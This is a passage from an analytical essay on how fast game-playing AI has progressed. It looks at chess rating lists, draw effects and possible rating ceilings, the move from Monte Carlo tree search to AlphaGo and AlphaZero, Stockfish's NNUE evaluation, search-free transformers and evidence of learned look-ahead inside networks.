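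The size of the discontinuity, in years of progress, depends on the trend we compare it with. If normal progress was 60 points a year, one year accounts for 60 of the 302 points, and the other 242 equal about four more years of progress. At 50 points a year, the excess equals about five years. On the old computer, Rybka 3 would have been only 81 points above the 60-point trend, or a little over a year of progress.

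That understates the software improvement, because the trend of 60 points a year includes gains from faster hardware. If about half of that trend came from software, Rybka 3's gain of 80 to 141 points put it roughly two to four years ahead of the software trend.

The half of the jump that came from hardware reflects when the association bought computers more than how chess machines improved. Home computers got faster throughout the years when the testers kept using the Athlon. If the testers had upgraded every year, the ratings before 2008 would have been higher and the jump smaller.

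### More draws, smaller gaps

Draws shrink rating gaps at the top of the lists, as they did in the self-play matches. Suppose engine A wins three games for every one that it loses to engine B. If 40% of their games are drawn, A wins 45 games in 100, loses 15 and scores 65%. The gap is

D = 400 × log₁₀(0.65 / 0.35) = 108 points.

If 80% of their games are drawn, A wins 15%, loses 5% and scores 55%, which makes the gap 35 points. The last column shows how many games it takes for A's score to be two standard errors above 50%.

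| Draws | A's wins and losses in 100 games | Score | Rating gap | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75 and 25 | 75% | 191 | 12 |
| 40% | 45 and 15 | 65% | 108 | 23 |
| 60% | 30 and 10 | 60% | 70 | 36 |
| 80% | 15 and 5 | 55% | 35 | 76 |
| 90% | 7.5 and 2.5 | 52.5% | 17 | 156 |

In Cooper's figures for CCRL, the draw rate between equally strong engines rose from 47% in 2007 to 58% in 2012. That change alone would cut the gap between A and B from 94 points to 74.

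The leading engines are now very close in rating. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) puts Stockfish 13 first with 3,578 points and two rivals five and nine points behind. The SSDF has long told readers to ignore differences of 10 to 20 points, so the list could not show which of the three was best. The top rating had risen only 20 points in the 18 months since July 2020, while the old trend would have added about 75. The testers' fastest computer was several years old, and more draws would also slow the rise, so the slowdown doesn't show that engines had stopped improving.

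Some testers responded by starting games from opening positions that give White a clear advantage. Each engine plays each position once as White and once as Black, so neither benefits overall. This produces more decisive games and larger rating gaps, but the gaps grow less than expected from the table because the weaker engine also wins some games as White.

In *CCRL 40/15, 2m1s and FRC 40/2 lists updated (02-03-2024)* (2024), CCRL's testers argued about the change. One participant called it pointless to keep testing top engines in the traditional way and preferred Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Graham Banks replied that anything else would "skew and invalidate all of our testing". Both arguments have merit. Unbalanced openings make it easier to see which engine is better, but the resulting ratings cannot continue the old series because a rating point no longer means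 the same thing.

### A possible ceiling

If chess is a draw with perfect play, which most players believe but nobody has proved, then ratings may have an upper limit. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that a strong enough engine can always keep the game within drawn positions. Two such engines would draw every game, so extra computation would not help either gain points from the other. He puts the limit at about 4,000, but the article includes no calculation of that number and consists largely of ChatGPT's answers.

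One reader put the limit at 3,700 to 3,800 by extrapolating draw rates. A participant in the discussion of Banks's figures got 4,200 from the same kind of evidence. These estimates can't be compared closely, because the rating lists differ in level by at least 100 points.

The argument supports a ceiling but not a particular number. Suppose the best engine on a list would lose two games in 100 to a perfect player and draw the rest. The perfect player would score 51% and be rated only 7 points higher. If the engine lost 20 games in 100, the gap would be 70 points. The ceiling therefore depends on how often the best engines still make losing mistakes. That depends on the openings and on how the perfect player chooses among drawing moves, since setting difficult problems would win more games than playing safe.

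Uri Blass and Robert Hyatt had disagreed about this years earlier in the thread mcostalba started. Blass thought an engine searching 40 plies in the middlegame, with the right opening book, might be practically unbeatable long before it could work out every position's true result. Hyatt thought deeper search would keep winning games until an engine could see to the end of the game. If Blass is right, engines could keep searching deeper with almost no change in their ratings.

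### How much of the smooth line comes from the method

These lists are arguably the best long record of any AI capability. The rules of chess have not changed, game results decide the ratings, and the opponents improve along with the programs. Around 1990 some readers wanted to replace the Swedish list with a set of test positions. Grottling replied that programmers would store the answers in their opening books, and that 100 games tested a program on about as many decisions as 6,000 positions would.

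A simple check also supported the size of the list's rating gaps. By 1990 the association had tested nine programs at two speeds each, and the faster copy gained an average of 88 points per doubling of speed, close to what other experiments suggested. CCRL and CEGT, which used different testers and openings, both rated Rybka 3 far above its predecessor. Rating lists give very strong evidence of which of two engines is stronger, and roughly by how much, as long as the engines are not too far apart or too close to the top.

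The trend's smoothness is less impressive, because some of it comes from how people construct the line. Plotting only the best program at each date hides the uneven progress of individual programs, and using year-end figures hides when jumps happened within a year. On the Swedish list, faster computers also keep adding points whether or not the software improves. On CCRL's list, which removes most of the hardware gains, Grace found that nearly all the progress between 2006 and 2013 came in one jump.

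Large rating gaps are also sums of smaller ones. Banks put Stockfish 17 950 points above Spike 1.1, which won an amateur championship in 2006. At that gap Spike would manage one draw in about 120 games, so testers don't measure it directly. They infer it from games involving engines of intermediate strength, and if the smaller gaps are exaggerated, the total is too. The result also depends on the method of calculation. The gap was more than 1,100 points on CEGT's list, which uses a different rating program. Banks told Kaufman in *CCRL question re bayeselo* that CCRL had tried other settings for its own rating program but kept the defaults.

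Finally, the line is straight partly because Elo's scale is logarithmic. A gain of 50 points a year multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by 1.33 each year. A plot of its percentage score against that opponent would be S-shaped. A program that started 500 points behind would score 5% at first, 50% after ten years and 95% after twenty. Its score would then rise very little, even if its rating kept rising at the same rate.

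## 2006 to 2020: neural networks in Go and chess

Nearly every engine on the chess rating lists before 2018 used alpha-beta search, so the lists provide little evidence about engines that work differently. Go programmers needed a different method much earlier, because deeper full-width search had never produced strong play in Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that Go has about 250 legal moves per position and games of about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess.

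Even with perfect move ordering, the effective branching factor in Go is about 16, the square root of 250. A program that searched a billion positions would look 7½ plies ahead, compared with about 11½ in chess, and doubling its speed would add only a quarter of a ply.

Go positions were also very hard to evaluate. A chess program can estimate roughly who is ahead by counting pieces, but all the stones in Go are alike and their value depends on the position around them. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, nobody managed to write successful rules for judging a Go position, so programs had to learn how to do it.

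### Monte Carlo tree search

A program can also judge a Go position by finishing the game. It plays random moves for both sides to the end, notes who won, and repeats this many times. The share of wins is its estimate, and each of these quick games is a rollout. In 2006 Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, described how to grow a search tree from such estimates. In its usual form, the method repeats four steps:

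1. Move down the tree from the current position, choosing moves that have scored well so far or that have had few tries.
2. At the edge of the tree, add a new position.
3. Play a rollout from there to the end of the game.
4. Pass the result back up the path and update the average of every move on it.

One pass through these steps is called a simulation. In Coulom's version, the value of a position starts as an average over the replies tried and moves towards the minimax score as more simulations are run.

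The resulting tree has no fixed depth. If 80% of the simulations at each position continue with the favoured move, only one of 1,600 simulations is left after about 33 plies of the main line. A rival first move that gets 1% of the simulations, or 16, has a main line that ends after about a dozen plies, and most of the other 250 moves may get no simulations. A full-width search of 1,600 positions would not finish its third ply, even with perfect pruning.

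Each rollout also runs to the end of the game, often more than 100 moves away, though its moves are almost random. So the program's depth could be 33 plies, a dozen, or the whole game, depending on what we count. None of these measures fits the old formulas for converting depth into rating points.

Monte Carlo programs were much stronger at Go than GnuGo, which used the best search methods from before 2006. In a tournament that Silver and his co-authors ran with about five seconds per move, GnuGo had a rating of 431, while the Monte Carlo programs Pachi and Crazy Stone, the latter written by Coulom, reached 1,298 and 1,929. On the online server KGS, GnuGo had reached the amateur rank of 5 kyu and Crazy Stone 6 dan, ten ranks higher.

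Tree search accounts for only part of that 1,500-point difference. Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors and GnuGo on one, and the strongest programs had also learned from expert games which moves to try. Even so, Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013) judged in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* that Go programs were still far weaker than the best humans.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from strong amateurs' games, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The value network estimates who will win. It was trained on another 30 million positions, each from a different game the program played against itself.

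During a search, the policy network steers the simulations towards likely moves. AlphaGo then scores each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout. The networks are slow. The policy network takes 3 milliseconds to choose a move, compared with 2 microseconds for the simple rule used in rollouts. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its first match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

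AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015. It won the five formal games 5–0 and five faster informal games 3–2. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap, which experts had thought was at least a decade away.

AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs and was rated 2,890. With 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs, it was rated 3,140. The policy network alone, playing its preferred move without search, was rated 1,517. Search therefore added nearly 1,400 points to the single-machine version's rating.

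### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. It used one network for both move probabilities and values, and it played no rollouts. It began with random moves and played against itself, running 1,600 simulations per move in about 0.4 seconds.

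The search usually finds better moves than the network proposes. Training therefore adjusts the network to match the moves that the search ranked highest, and to predict the winner of the game. The next search uses the improved network and finds better moves again. Over many rounds, the network learns to propose moves that previously required a search.

The table combines the published ratings. The tournaments in the two papers rated the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui almost the same, at 3,140 and 3,144, so their scales match closely. TPUs are Google's chips for running neural networks.

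| Program | Date | Main hardware | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | methods from before 2006 | 1 processor | 431 |
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 32 processors | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | October 2017 | – | 3,055 |
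| AlphaGo Zero, with search | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's network doesn't look ahead, yet it is rated 1,100 points above Crazy Stone, which simulated thousands of games before each move. Search still mattered, since five seconds of it added 2,130 points to the same network.

Search added more strength to AlphaGo Zero than to the first AlphaGo, although AlphaGo Zero's network was much stronger. The chess experiments suggested the opposite pattern, with extra depth adding less when an engine has better knowledge. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the chess experiments measured the gain from one more ply and the AlphaGo comparison measures the gain from a whole search. Draws also reduce the gains at high levels of play in chess, and Go has no draws.

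DeepMind also tested how much the design of the network mattered by training four networks on the same games and giving each AlphaGo Zero's search with five seconds per move. A newer type of network added over 600 points, and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. Some of the second gain came from faster computation, but the search method was the same in all four programs.

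### The break with the earlier Go trend

If we take GnuGo as the level of 2006, Go programs gained about 1,500 points in the nine years to Crazy Stone's 2015 version, or 166 a year. At that rate, AlphaGo was six years ahead of the trend when run on one machine and seven years ahead when run on many. DeepMind's programs gained another 2,000 points in the next two years. By October 2017 they were 3,250 points above Crazy Stone, a gain that would have taken almost twenty years at the earlier rate.

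These numbers depend heavily on which trend we choose. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from progress up to then and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was only about a year too early. Progress slowed after his forecast. AlphaGo arrived roughly on time if we extrapolate from the fast years after 2006, but years early if we use the trend over the whole period.

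The rating gaps may also be overstated. AlphaGo, running on one machine, was rated 961 points above Crazy Stone. A lead that large means about one loss in 250 games, so their games give little information about its exact size. AlphaGo also gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap and won 77% of those games, which corresponds to a lead of 210 points. The handicap had raised Crazy Stone's rating by about 600, which suggests a true gap nearer 800. AlphaGo Zero later won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, a result that sets no upper limit on the gap between those two programs.

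Some readers thought hardware explained much of the first jump. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* stressed hardware's "critical role" in AlphaGo's performance. The larger version of AlphaGo had about 4½ doublings of hardware over the single-machine version and was 250 points stronger, or 56 points per doubling. At that rate, it would take 17 doublings to explain the single-machine version's lead over Crazy Stone. AlphaGo Zero then beat the version that had played Lee Sedol, using a twelfth as many TPUs. The hardware argument still has some force for training, because earlier Go programmers could not have paid for millions of self-play games with a large network.

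The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, concluded instead that small changes in method can produce large jumps in performance, because he thought AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go. Tree search, neural networks and self-play did all exist before AlphaGo, and the published ratings also support him on the speed of the change. But the ratings show a series of improved programs over two years, so we cannot tell from them whether any single idea caused a jump inside DeepMind.

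### How AlphaZero searches

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) applied the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. The program, AlphaZero, started with the rules and learned the rest from self-play. It had no handwritten evaluation function, opening book or alpha-beta search.

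AlphaZero's search favours moves with a high value, a high probability from the network and few tries so far. AlphaGo Zero's formula shows how the three combine. At each position, the program follows the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the total for all moves in the position, and c is a constant. Suppose a position has only three legal moves, c is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations.

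| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| B | 38% | 19 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| C | 2% | 1 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The program tries B next, although A has the better average. If the averages stay the same, it doesn't try C again until about 2,600 simulations have passed. The network's low rating of C saves a lot of searching, but the program may take a long time to return to a strong move that looks bad at first. Shannon's selective search carried the same risk, but AlphaZero never rules a move out completely, and it learned which moves to try from millions of games.

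The first paper reported that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish, the 2016 champion of a leading engine tournament, searched 70 million. The 2018 paper reported 60,000 and 60 million. A participant in the forum thread *Alphazero news* quoted the exact averages as 63,000 and 58.1 million, so Stockfish examined about 900 times as many positions. In the DeepMind blog post *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) wrote that a human grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands and the best traditional engines tens of millions.

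AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than traditional engines, but counting positions exaggerates the difference in computation. Evaluating a position with a large network takes several orders of magnitude more work than evaluating it with a traditional evaluation function.

### The dispute over the first match

In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 (25 as White and three as Black) and drawing 72. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points.

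Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the match conditions strange in a statement to Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*. He made four complaints:

- Each move had a fixed limit of one minute, so Stockfish could not use its carefully tuned rules for spending extra time at critical moments.
- The version of Stockfish was a year old.
- It ran with 64 search threads, far more than its developers had properly tested.
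- Its hash table, the memory in which an engine stores positions it has already searched, was much too small for that many threads.

A rough calculation supports the last complaint, about the size of Stockfish's hash table. At ten bytes per position, the one-gigabyte table could hold about 100 million positions, while the engine searched about 4 billion in a minute. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. He also thought the fuss about "4 hours of learning", the time AlphaZero needed to overtake Stockfish, was misleading, because DeepMind had used 5,000 TPUs to generate the training games. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that AlphaZero also had much better hardware in the match.

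A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a new 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the engine championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, scoring 57.5% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of 52 Elo.

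DeepMind ran further matches against a newer Stockfish, against a version with a strong opening book, and from the championship's starting positions, and AlphaZero won them all. Matthew Lai, one of its programmers, wrote in *Alphazero news* that the newer Stockfish was very close to Stockfish 9 and did about as well as Stockfish 8.

Romstad was right that the first match did not measure the gap properly, and he was right about the draws. In the later matches, draws rose from 72% to 84% and AlphaZero's lead halved. But those matches addressed most of his specific complaints, and AlphaZero was still clearly stronger. The two programs could not be compared on equal hardware, because Stockfish could not use TPUs and AlphaZero's design depended on them.

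AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, when it examined about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. Cutting its time to a tenth, which is 3.3 halvings, therefore lowered its rating by less than the 52 Elo points it led by at full time, or less than 16 points per halving on average. Thinking time made more difference in shogi. AlphaZero won 91% of its games against the champion program Elmo at full time and 46% with a hundredth of the time. If we treat those percentages as scores, each halving lowered its rating by about 65 points.

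Grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave noticed that in games from the first match, Stockfish's evaluation would show no problem for about 20 moves while AlphaZero was already winning, and then Stockfish's position would collapse. He attributed this to the horizon effect. Stockfish examined hundreds of times more positions than AlphaZero, but it still missed events beyond its search horizon. AlphaZero may not have calculated that far either, but its network had learned from finished games which positions tend to win.

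DeepMind did not release AlphaZero. Romstad had suggested that an open-source project might train a similar engine if enough volunteers lent their computers, and Leela Chess Zero did this. Its networks soon competed with the best traditional engines, and the positions it evaluated later helped train Stockfish.

### NNUE in Stockfish

Stockfish adopted a neural network in August 2020 but kept its alpha-beta search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the new evaluation function, NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), came from shogi programs. It is small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Its developers trained it on millions of positions that an engine had scored with a search of moderate depth, so it learns to predict what such a search would find. When Stockfish calls the network at its search horizon, it gets some of the benefit of searching further, but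 its reported depth does not include this.

The incremental updating works because a chess move changes very little on the board. The first layer of the network has an input for every combination of king position, piece and square. Each input has its own list of numbers, and the layer adds up the lists for the pieces on the board. At the start of a game there are 30 pieces besides the kings, so a full calculation adds 30 lists. When a knight moves, the engine subtracts the list for its old square and adds the list for its new one, which is two operations instead of 30. A capture needs one more subtraction. When a king moves, the engine has to recalculate the lists that depend on it, but most moves in a search are not king moves. The later layers are small enough to recalculate in full for every position.

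The network still made the engine slower. The chess server Lichess found that Stockfish could search 2.25 million positions with the new evaluation in the time it took to search 4 million with the old one. The new speed was therefore 56% of the old, a loss of 0.8 doublings. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, put it at half.

Stockfish's developers played the two evaluations against each other at equal time, so their results already include the loss of speed.

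| Conditions | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds + 0.1 per move, 1 thread | 60,000 | 24,193 | 27,264 | 8,543 | 93 points |
| 20 seconds + 0.2 per move, 8 threads | 40,000 | 12,756 | 24,567 | 2,677 | 89 points |

Each test has a margin of error of about two points. If doubling the speed added 70 points in such fast games, the slower search lost nearly 60 points, and the network would have gained about 150 points with equal numbers of positions searched.

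The second test had about sixteen times as much computation as the first. Wins per loss rose from 2.8 to 4.8, which suggests that the network's advantage grew with deeper search. The gain in rating fell slightly because draws rose from 45% of games to 61%, so we might draw the opposite conclusion from the rating alone.

The developers soon recovered some speed. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, a change the same month made the engine use the network only when material was fairly even, and the old evaluation otherwise. The engine became up to 10% faster and gained about 20 points.

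The last test before Stockfish 12's release put it 130 points above Stockfish 11, with 20,008 wins and 2,129 losses in 49,862 games. Jouni posted the result in Steppenwolf's thread *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?*. The Stockfish team attributed the gain to the network and to tuning the whole engine around it. An independent test in July, reported in the thread *SPCC*, had already put an early version 112 points ahead, though over only about 1,000 games.

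### The size of the jump in depth, rating and method

The table lists three changes of program. Pachi is a weaker reference point than Crazy Stone, but its number of simulations is known. The figure for AlphaGo Zero assumes it maintained its training speed for five seconds.

| Change | Positions or simulations | Reported depth | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi to AlphaGo Zero | 400,000 to about 20,000 per move | no comparable figure | +3,900 |
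| Stockfish 8 to AlphaZero | 60 million to 60,000 per second | no comparable figure | +52 |
| Old evaluation to NNUE | down 44% per second | about 0.8 of a ply less, by calculation | +89 to +93 |

Each time, strength rose while the number of positions fell.

Nominal search depth does not capture the largest change in method since the first chess machines. A graph of Stockfish's reported depth would show almost no change in 2020. At a branching factor near 2, the slower neural network evaluation reduces depth by about 0.8 of a ply at equal time, which two or three years of faster computers would normally restore. AlphaZero and the Go programs could not be plotted at all, because their search trees have no nominal depth.

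The jump in rating was very large in Go and small in chess. In Go, the first AlphaGo's gain equaled six or seven years of progress at the earlier average rate, and by the end of 2017 the gain had reached nearly twenty years. In chess, Stockfish's developers wrote that version 11, which had no network, was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero two years earlier. At that rate of 75 points a year, AlphaZero's lead of 52 points equals about eight months of progress, and even the disputed figure of 100 points equals sixteen months.

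Those 150 points may be inflated, as may other results from games between versions of one engine. Lai's remark about Stockfish 9 suggests that some of the progress made little difference against AlphaZero.

We can measure NNUE's effect against Stockfish's gain of about 400 points between 2016 and 2021, or 80 a year, but that total includes NNUE's own contribution. Without the network's 93 points, the rate is 61 a year, so the network added about as much as a year and a half of other progress. If we treat all 130 points of Stockfish 12 as the jump, the same calculation gives nearly two and a half years. A participant in *SPCC* guessed that the old evaluation would need three years to catch up. All these estimates are well below the ten years that AI Impacts used as its threshold for a large discontinuity.

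Part of the difference between the games comes from the rating scale, because draws shrink rating gaps. AlphaZero won 26 games for every one it lost to Stockfish, which would have been a lead of 565 points without the draws. In shogi, where draws are rare, the same algorithm beat the champion program by about 400 points. Go programs also had more room to improve, since they were still weaker than professionals in 2015, while chess engines had been well above the best humans for a decade. *truth from zero* (2017) notes that AlphaGo Zero's rating was more than 1,500 points above the best human's, a far larger margin than chess engines have reached.

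Engine methods changed abruptly in both games. AlphaZero replaced the evaluation function, the move ordering and the search. NNUE replaced only the evaluation, which made it easy to add to existing engines. Other programmers adopted it within about a year. Most of the strongest chess engines therefore still use alpha-beta search, with a learned evaluation at the end of each line.

A forecaster who relied on search depth alone would have been badly wrong about Go. Raising a full-width search in Go from 7½ plies to the 12 that Deep Blue reached in chess takes about 18 doublings of computation. Chess programs' computing power grew by 38% a year, and at that rate 18 doublings would take nearly 40 years. Nobody knew whether 12 plies would be enough in Go.

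In chess, the same forecaster would have got the direction wrong twice. AlphaZero searched about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, which is ten halvings, or about ten plies at a branching factor of 2. Ferreira measured 66 points per ply at depth 20, so AlphaZero should have been 660 points weaker. Hippke found much lower returns for Stockfish 8, but these would still have made AlphaZero about 240 points weaker. It was actually 52 points stronger. NNUE reduced Stockfish's search depth by 0.8 of a ply, which implied a drop of 20 to 55 points, but Stockfish gained about 90.

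## 2019 to 2026: strong play with little or no search

Since AlphaZero, researchers have removed search altogether, and large networks still play strong chess. Such a program has a search horizon of one ply or none, so its strength must come from looking ahead that was either done during training or happens inside the network as it plays.

### Learning from Stockfish's searches

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict Stockfish 16's estimate of the chance of winning after a move, given only the position and the move. To create the training data, they took 10 million games from the Lichess server and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion examples and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years.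 The largest transformer had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The network scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, without examining any replies. The team also tried a design that scores the position after each legal move, which is a one-ply search, and one that names a move directly, with no search at all. Small versions of the three designs solved 83%, 78% and 66% of test puzzles, in that order. The first design had nearly thirty times as many training examples as each of the other two, which explains most of its advantage. The team thinks the third did worse than the second largely because it learned only from Stockfish's best moves, more than because it lacked the extra ply.

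The largest network reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.3% of the positions appeared in its training data, so it could not have memorised most of the answers.

Against other programs on Lichess, the same network was rated only 2,299, almost 600 points below its rating against humans. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons. Humans resign hopeless positions, whereas programs play on, which gives the network more chances to spoil a win. Humans and programs seldom play each other on Lichess, so the two ratings may not be on the same scale. A chess master who looked at the games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably than people do. The team did not measure how much each reason contributes. If tactical mistakes account for much of the gap, the network's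 rating against humans does not reflect a weakness that search would correct.

A tournament between programs puts them on one scale.

| Program | Search during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy network | none | 1,777 |
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | none | 2,025 |
| Leela Chess Zero's policy network | none | 2,292 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | none | 2,299 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2,470 |
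| Stockfish 16, the teacher | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations per move | 2,858 |

The first four programs have the same search depth, yet their ratings span more than 500 points. The largest transformer is rated 412 points below its teacher, and a search of 400 simulations raises the rating of Leela's network by 566 points. Networks can therefore learn much of what a search finds, but these have not learned all of it.

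The transformer also has two weaknesses because its input is only the current position. It can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows the opponent to claim a draw. It also sometimes fails to finish a won game, because many moves look equally winning. The team added a rule for each weakness. Under the second, when the network and Stockfish both score the network's top five moves above 99%, the program plays Stockfish's choice among them. The Lichess ratings therefore include some help from search in positions that were already won.

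### How much training replaces a search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how training and search trade off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions during training, and rated them by playing them against each other. On the 9×9 board, Jones also varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes per move.

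For every tenfold increase in training computation, a program needed about 15 times less computation during play to reach the same strength, until the search was down to a single node. For example, a network that needs 512 nodes per move to play at a certain level would need about 34 with ten times the training, two or three with a hundred times, and no search with about two hundred times. Its strength would stay the same while its search horizon disappeared.

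Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's choices in all the positions it might meet. But training is done once and search is repeated at every move, so if a program plays enough games, extra training will eventually save more compute on search than it used.

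The exact rate may not apply to chess. Jones's best networks matched perfect play on the 9×9 Hex board, so search could improve their play very little. Chess networks are far from perfect play, and Jones warned that the smooth results might be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

### What search still adds

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small AlphaZero-style network, with 6.3 million parameters, for two and a half days on hardware that cost $43 to rent. Late in training, he tested three saved versions with 64 and 400 search simulations per move.

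| Saved version | 64 searches | 400 searches | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2,331 | 2,710 | 379 |
| 960 | 2,335 | 2,714 | 379 |
| 1,020 | 2,347 | 2,658 | 311 |

Going from 64 to 400 searches is 2.6 doublings, so each doubling added about 135 points on average. This figure is rough because each rating comes from 100 games, and the two columns come from matches against different Stockfish settings, whose ratings Braun took from a published chart. In another of his tests, the same network with the same search got ratings 128 points apart against two Stockfish settings.

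A test against a single opponent avoids this problem. The network scored 32% with 200 searches, 54% with 400 and 75% with 1,600. By Elo's formula, the first doubling added about 160 points and the next two averaged about 80 each. Doublings added even less at higher budgets. Braun's final network was rated 2,925 with 1,000 searches, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000, so the last tenfold increase added about 41 points per doubling.

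By then, more training had almost stopped improving Braun's network, but search still added hundreds of points. Between the first and last versions in the table, the rating with 64 searches rose by 16 points and the rating with 400 searches did not rise. Jones's exchange rate can apply only while training still improves the network.

Braun also trained a smaller copy of the network, with about a thirteenth of the parameters. It reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, roughly the level the full network reached with 1,000. So two programs of similar strength can differ a hundredfold in how much they search, even when the smaller one learned from the larger one's games.

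### Look-ahead inside a network

A network that runs no search could still work through future moves in its layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's policy network, a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares.

The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook mates on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its internal numbers for h4 should affect its choice of move, even though no piece goes there until the third ply.

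Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives the correct move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered board, chosen so that the change greatly affects Leela's choice but hardly affects the weaker network's.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but replace the internal numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

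In a middle layer, replacing the numbers for the third ply's landing square reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the numbers for the most influential unrelated square reduced the log odds by 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the third ply's landing square to the first's through an attention weight, a number that sets how strongly one square's information affects another's. Setting this one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple model trained on the network's internal numbers predicted the third ply's landing square correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of model on a network with random parameters.

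These experiments followed one line of play to the third ply, the player's own next move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended them to the fifth and seventh plies and found that the seventh had a weak but detectable influence. Cruz also used 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good. Disrupting the third ply of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that the network compares alternatives.

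Pattern recognition could produce much the same results. A network trained on thousands of sacrifices followed by mate might recognise the whole combination at once, including the square where the mate occurs. In 83% of Jenner's puzzles, Black's reply lands on the same square as White's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Cruz found that the key component responds strongly to some arrangements of landing squares and hardly at all to others. But it responds to the same arrangement whether it occurs at plies one to three, three to five or five to seven, which looks more like a reusable step of calculation than a store of separate combinations. Cruz concluded that the experiments cannot show whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

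The experiments show that information about later moves affects the network's choice in these puzzles. Even if we count all of this as look-ahead, it reaches seven plies at most, and only weakly, so it is shallower than Belle's full-width search.

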